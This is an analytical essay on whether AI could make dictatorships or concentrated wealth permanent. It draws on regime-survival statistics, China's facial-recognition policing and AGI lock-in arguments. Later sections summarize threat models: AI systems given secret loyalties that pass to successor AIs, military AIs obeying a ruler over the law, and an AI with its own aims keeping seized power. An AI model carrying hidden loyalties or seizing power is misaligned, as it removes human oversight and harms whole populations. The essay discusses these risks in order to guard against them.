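Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coups, uprisings or invasions gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. These are simple comparisons, so other differences between the countries may explain the gap. Rulers refuse to negotiate partly because losing power is dangerous. Of the leaders who had ruled largely alone, 69% were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing power. The rulers with the most to fear from leaving would have the strongest reason to use AI to stay in power.

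### How often damaged democracies recover

A democracy that has begun to erode can recover, but few recoveries last. A 2025 V-Dem policy brief examines 99 periods of decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of them, a much higher share than Brownlee and Miao found using other definitions. But in 46% of all the declines, the country became a democracy again soon after the breakdown.

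Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, also included declines in countries that were already undemocratic. They found that 48% of all declines since 1900 turned around, and 70% of those in the past thirty years. In 93% of the turnarounds, the country returned to or exceeded its earlier level of democracy.

Those figures measure how far a country recovered, but not whether the recovery lasted. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, found that almost all countries that had lost democracy and regained it since 1994 failed to sustain the recovery. In Spokane Public Radio's *After backsliding democracy often comes back weaker and more fragile* (2026), Cheeseman said that 90% of these recoveries did not last five years. Bianchi and colleagues attribute these failures to lasting damage from authoritarian rule, new governments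 that keep the powers their predecessors took, and a world that has become more tolerant of dictators.

Somer and McCoy (2026) set a stricter standard, requiring a return to the original quality of democracy. Only four of the 25 countries that had backslid since 1990 met it, and only Sri Lanka had done so for more than five years. Guatemala and Poland had been recovering since 2023. The Czech Republic had been recovering since 2021, but in 2025 its voters returned to power Andrej Babiš, who had led the country during its earlier decline.

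Stopping a democratic decline quickly seems to matter. V-Dem found that no democracy had broken down and then returned to its previous level if the decline lasted more than ten years, except possibly Bolivia. This limit applies to the length of the decline, so a country that has been a dictatorship for more than a decade can still become democratic again. Portugal lost its democracy in 1926 and regained it after a military coup in 1974, though many Portuguese died before then.

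### How unlikely collapse would have to become

If dictatorships had a 5% chance of ending in any given year, 95% would remain after one year, about 90% after two, and just under half after 14. For half of them to last a thousand years, the yearly chance would have to be about 0.07%, roughly 70 times lower.

| Yearly chance of ending | Time until half have ended | Share still in power after 100 years |
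|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | About one in a million |
| 5% | 14 years | 0.6% |
| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | 13% |
| 0.07% | 1,000 years | 93% |

Lock-in does not have to last a thousand years, but the calculation gives an idea of how large a change AI would have to make.

AI would also have to deal with nearly every threat to a regime at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 5% yearly risk of a regime falling is made up of 3 points for coups and splits among insiders, 1 point for protests and strikes, and half a point each for struggles after a ruler's death and defeat by foreigners. If AI ended protests and strikes, the yearly risk would be 4%, and half of such regimes would still be gone within 17 years. If AI removed every danger except foreign defeat, half would be gone in about 140 years.

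Surveillance that stops demonstrations would do little by itself to make a regime permanent, because most dictators lose power to people other than protesters.

### Soldiers, informers and mortal rulers

Rulers depend on soldiers and police who might refuse to fire. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people from a wider range of backgrounds, including relatives and neighbours of the soldiers sent to stop them. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides.

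It is hard to tell how often desertions bring governments down, because soldiers also desert governments that already seem to be losing. A few refusals may not be enough to stop a crackdown. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and their soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Nonviolent protest has also become less effective, and armed robots are not the reason. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded.

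Armed machines could not refuse orders, and rulers would not have to buy their loyalty with pay and privileges. No government has such an army, because drones still need people to launch, direct and repair them. But a ruler might not need to replace the whole army. A few thousand reliable machines in the capital could be enough to stop a coup or clear protesters from a square.

Secret police also need many people. In 1989 East Germany's employed about 91,000 people and had more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Even so, they could not listen to everyone, and the state collapsed. AI can transcribe calls, read messages and recognise faces for a tiny fraction of the cost, so a government could watch a whole population with a small staff. Fewer people would then know its secrets or be able to sabotage its work.

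Death also limits how long a ruler can hold power. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), suggests that advanced AI might remove this limit by speeding up medical research until ageing stops, or by producing a close digital copy of the ruler. If Stalin had been able to copy himself, he could have put a copy in every Politburo seat and police post. Neither technology exists today. Many regimes have managed succession without them, as North Korea's has twice by passing power from father to son, so a ruler's immortality would remove one of several dangers to a regime.

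### What facial recognition did to protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence so far that AI strengthens a dictatorship. The economists combined counts of protests and other unrest in Chinese prefectures, taken from a database of news events, with records of local government purchases. When a prefecture had more unrest, its police bought more facial-recognition AI in the following quarter. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation led to an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate was nearly twice as large when the economists used weather as an instrumental variable to isolate unrest unrelated to local politics.

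It is harder to establish whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most AI where they expect the most trouble. So Beraja and colleagues compared prefectures with different weather on days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China, since some weather makes people more likely to protest. The effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller where police had one standard deviation more AI, and smaller by half or more where they had also bought high-resolution cameras.

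Cameras without the AI made no difference. Neither did AI that other local departments bought, which suggests that the result does not simply come from well-run or technically advanced local governments.

Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This is a small, early example of a government needing fewer people to keep order. Within two years of their first police contract in an area with unrest, the companies that sold the AI had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and had become about three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other.

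Prefectures did not receive AI at random, so another difference between them could explain part of the study's result. The database includes only reported unrest, although the pattern was similar for types of unrest that censors probably treat differently. The estimates also concern everyday unrest, and reducing it by a quarter is far from making revolt impossible. Beraja and colleagues say that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI.

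In November 2022, despite this equipment, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's strict Covid controls. The police traced many of them afterwards, but within weeks the government had dropped most of the controls. It was also under pressure from the economy and the spread of the virus.

### Could AI keep a regime in power indefinitely?

In 2022 the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work that people can. They concluded that institutions run by AGI could competently pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

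MacAskill's essay retells the argument with the example of a government that dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent:

- It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
- It gives that AGI authority over the machines that serve as army and police, and has it stop anyone from building machines loyal to somebody else.
- It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
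- It regularly restarts the original version to check whether the AGIs in charge have drifted from their purpose. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

Identical copies of an AI can apply a government's rules in the same way for centuries, whereas human officials die and their successors read the rules differently or stop believing in them.

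This kind of lock-in need not be bad. Finnveden and colleagues use "lock-in" for any feature of society whose long-term future has become much less uncertain, so a permanent ban on slavery would count.

For the outcome to be impossible to reverse, several things must be true. The first is that machines can do all the work of enforcement. AI now does much office work, but no state can police its streets or repair its power lines without people.

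The second is that a government could give an AI exactly the goals it wants. Developers cannot yet do this reliably, and a mistake would last as long as the regime did. Comparing the AI with its original version would catch later changes in its goals, but not goals that were wrong from the start.

Rival states are a more familiar obstacle to lock-in. Foreign armies ended the Nazi dictatorship, and Tanzania's army drove out Uganda's dictator Idi Amin in 1979. MacAskill suggests three ways a regime could escape this threat. One country might pull so far ahead during a burst of AI-driven progress that it had no rivals left. Countries might sign treaties that AIs on both sides enforced. Or new weapons might favour defenders so strongly that no country could conquer another. The first depends on a small lead growing rapidly, which rivals could prevent by stealing or copying the technology. The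 other two would leave several independent countries, so people could still compare their government with others, and perhaps leave.

Technological change has destabilized many ruling groups, and AGI would presumably speed it up. MacAskill argues that this threat to rulers could end, because there may be a limited number of important inventions and a fast enough burst of progress could exhaust them. But a regime would first have to survive that burst, with new weapons and ideas arriving faster than ever.

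MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity" by which a regime might stay in power indefinitely. Rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty and 2.5% in the forty after that, halving each time. The chance of never losing power is then about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade instead, there would be an even chance of losing power within 66 years. Permanent rule therefore depends on rulers continuing to reduce their risk for as long as they rule, which the Soviet leaders failed to do despite having decades in power.

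Before locking anything in, a group that has seized power together may also split over whom the AGI should obey. A single ruler who keeps the right to change the AGI's instructions can lose that right to a rival, but giving it up would leave the ruler unable to correct mistakes or adapt to unforeseen events.

Even Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI may make this the most important century in history, called his own main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in a Cold Takes post on the subject, *Weak point in “most important century”*. That treatment relied on informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 report makes the case much more fully and carefully, but nobody has evidence from a society run by AGI.

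### Seizing power with very few people

People trying to set up a lasting dictatorship first have to take power, and they can fail if others refuse to help. The Soviet hardliners who tried to take over the government in August 1991 held the top posts in the army, the police and the KGB. They ordered elite troops to move against the Russian parliament, but officers refused to storm the building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

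Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove that need in three ways. A head of state could make the military's AI systems obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that the government later relied on, and that system might pass the loyalty on to the AIs it helped to build. Or a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI for long enough to use it for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

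The threat depends on who controls a few important systems, so governments and companies can reduce it before any coup. They can forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, let outsiders test systems for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest models. Armed forces can also keep people in the chain of command, although they would face pressure to remove those people if rivals' machines reacted faster.

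A commenter on the online forum LessWrong raised a different objection to *AI-enabled coups*. Plotters who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it, since they could no longer use other people to keep it under control. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power for itself. This risk gives a sensible plotter a reason to hesitate, but if the takeover succeeded, everyone else would lose control whether the plotters or the AI ended up in power.

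### Permanent ownership without a dictator

The distribution of wealth could also become locked in. Today a person without property can earn a wage and save part of it, and most people who move up do so through work. If wages disappeared, the distribution of wealth would depend almost entirely on who owned what at the time.

Suppose a small group of owners has 90 of a country's 100 units of wealth, and everyone else has 10. If everybody earns the same return and reinvests the same share of it, the ratio stays at nine to one. But people with little wealth need their returns to live on. If they spend all their returns while the owners earn 5% a year and reinvest four-fifths of it, after thirty years the owners have 292 units and everyone else still has 10, or about 3% of the total.

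Great fortunes have usually broken up eventually. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in 2017 that only four things have greatly reduced inequality: mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics. Epidemics did so partly by making workers scarce, which would not reduce inequality if machines did the work. Fortunes also shrink when heirs divide or waste them, but legal tools such as trusts can prevent this. In 1983, for example, South Dakota abolished its limit on how long a family trust could last, and an AI managing such a trust would not retire or grow careless.

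MacAskill's essay describes an extreme case. If people could settle other star systems, and those systems were easy to defend, whoever claimed or bought them first might hold them indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. This could all happen legally, without a dictator taking power.

Concentrated ownership is easier to reverse than a regime with an army of machines, because a parliament can tax fortunes or break up trusts. It would become permanent only if the owners also controlled policy, as they might through political capture, or if governments could not reach wealth held abroad.

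### How much of this needs displacement

AI-enabled coups and AGI-run constitutions do not require job losses first. Businesses often take years to adopt new technology, but a general can order the military to adopt it, so a government might have obedient machines while most people still have jobs.

| Route to lock-in | Part that displacement plays |
|---|---|
| A small group seizes power using AI | None needed, though it would leave fewer people able to resist |
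| Voters elect a strongman, who then uses AI to stay | It may supply the angry voters |
| Rulers stop needing citizens, as in gradual disempowerment | Essential |
| Ownership becomes permanent | Essential, because people with wages can still save |

Displacement may matter most after someone tries to seize power. In March 1920, rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and declared a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. The elected ministers fled, and their parties and the trade unions called a general strike. Trains stopped, the city lost water and electricity, many senior officials refused Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days.

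In July 1932, Chancellor Papen removed the elected government of Prussia, Germany's largest state. The Social Democrats led that government, which controlled a large police force. They and the unions considered another general strike but decided against it. With around six million people out of work, strikers would have been easy to replace and afraid of losing their jobs. Historians also point to the army's strength, the hope of winning the coming election, and the Communists' hostility to the Social Democrats. The unions also did not strike when Hitler took office six months later.

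Mass unemployment therefore seems to have weakened German democracy's best defence. Displacement by AI could do the same more thoroughly, because few people would have jobs to strike from, and AI could also do the work of officials who refused to obey.

Displaced workers could still protest, ask foreign governments for help, and vote as long as elections were fair. Soldiers could still change sides wherever armies still employed them. Each of these has been enough to bring down some dictators, so the order of events matters. A country that displaced its workers while its soldiers, courts and elections were still independent would have time to correct mistakes. If a ruler already had obedient machines in place of soldiers when workers lost the power to strike, the country might never get another chance to correct them.

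Mass unemployment helped discourage resistance to a seizure of power in Germany in 1932, but this is a single case, and the lack of resistance had several other causes. The claim that AI would help rulers suppress displaced workers is extrapolated from the use of facial recognition in China. The idea that AI could make rule or ownership permanent is speculative.
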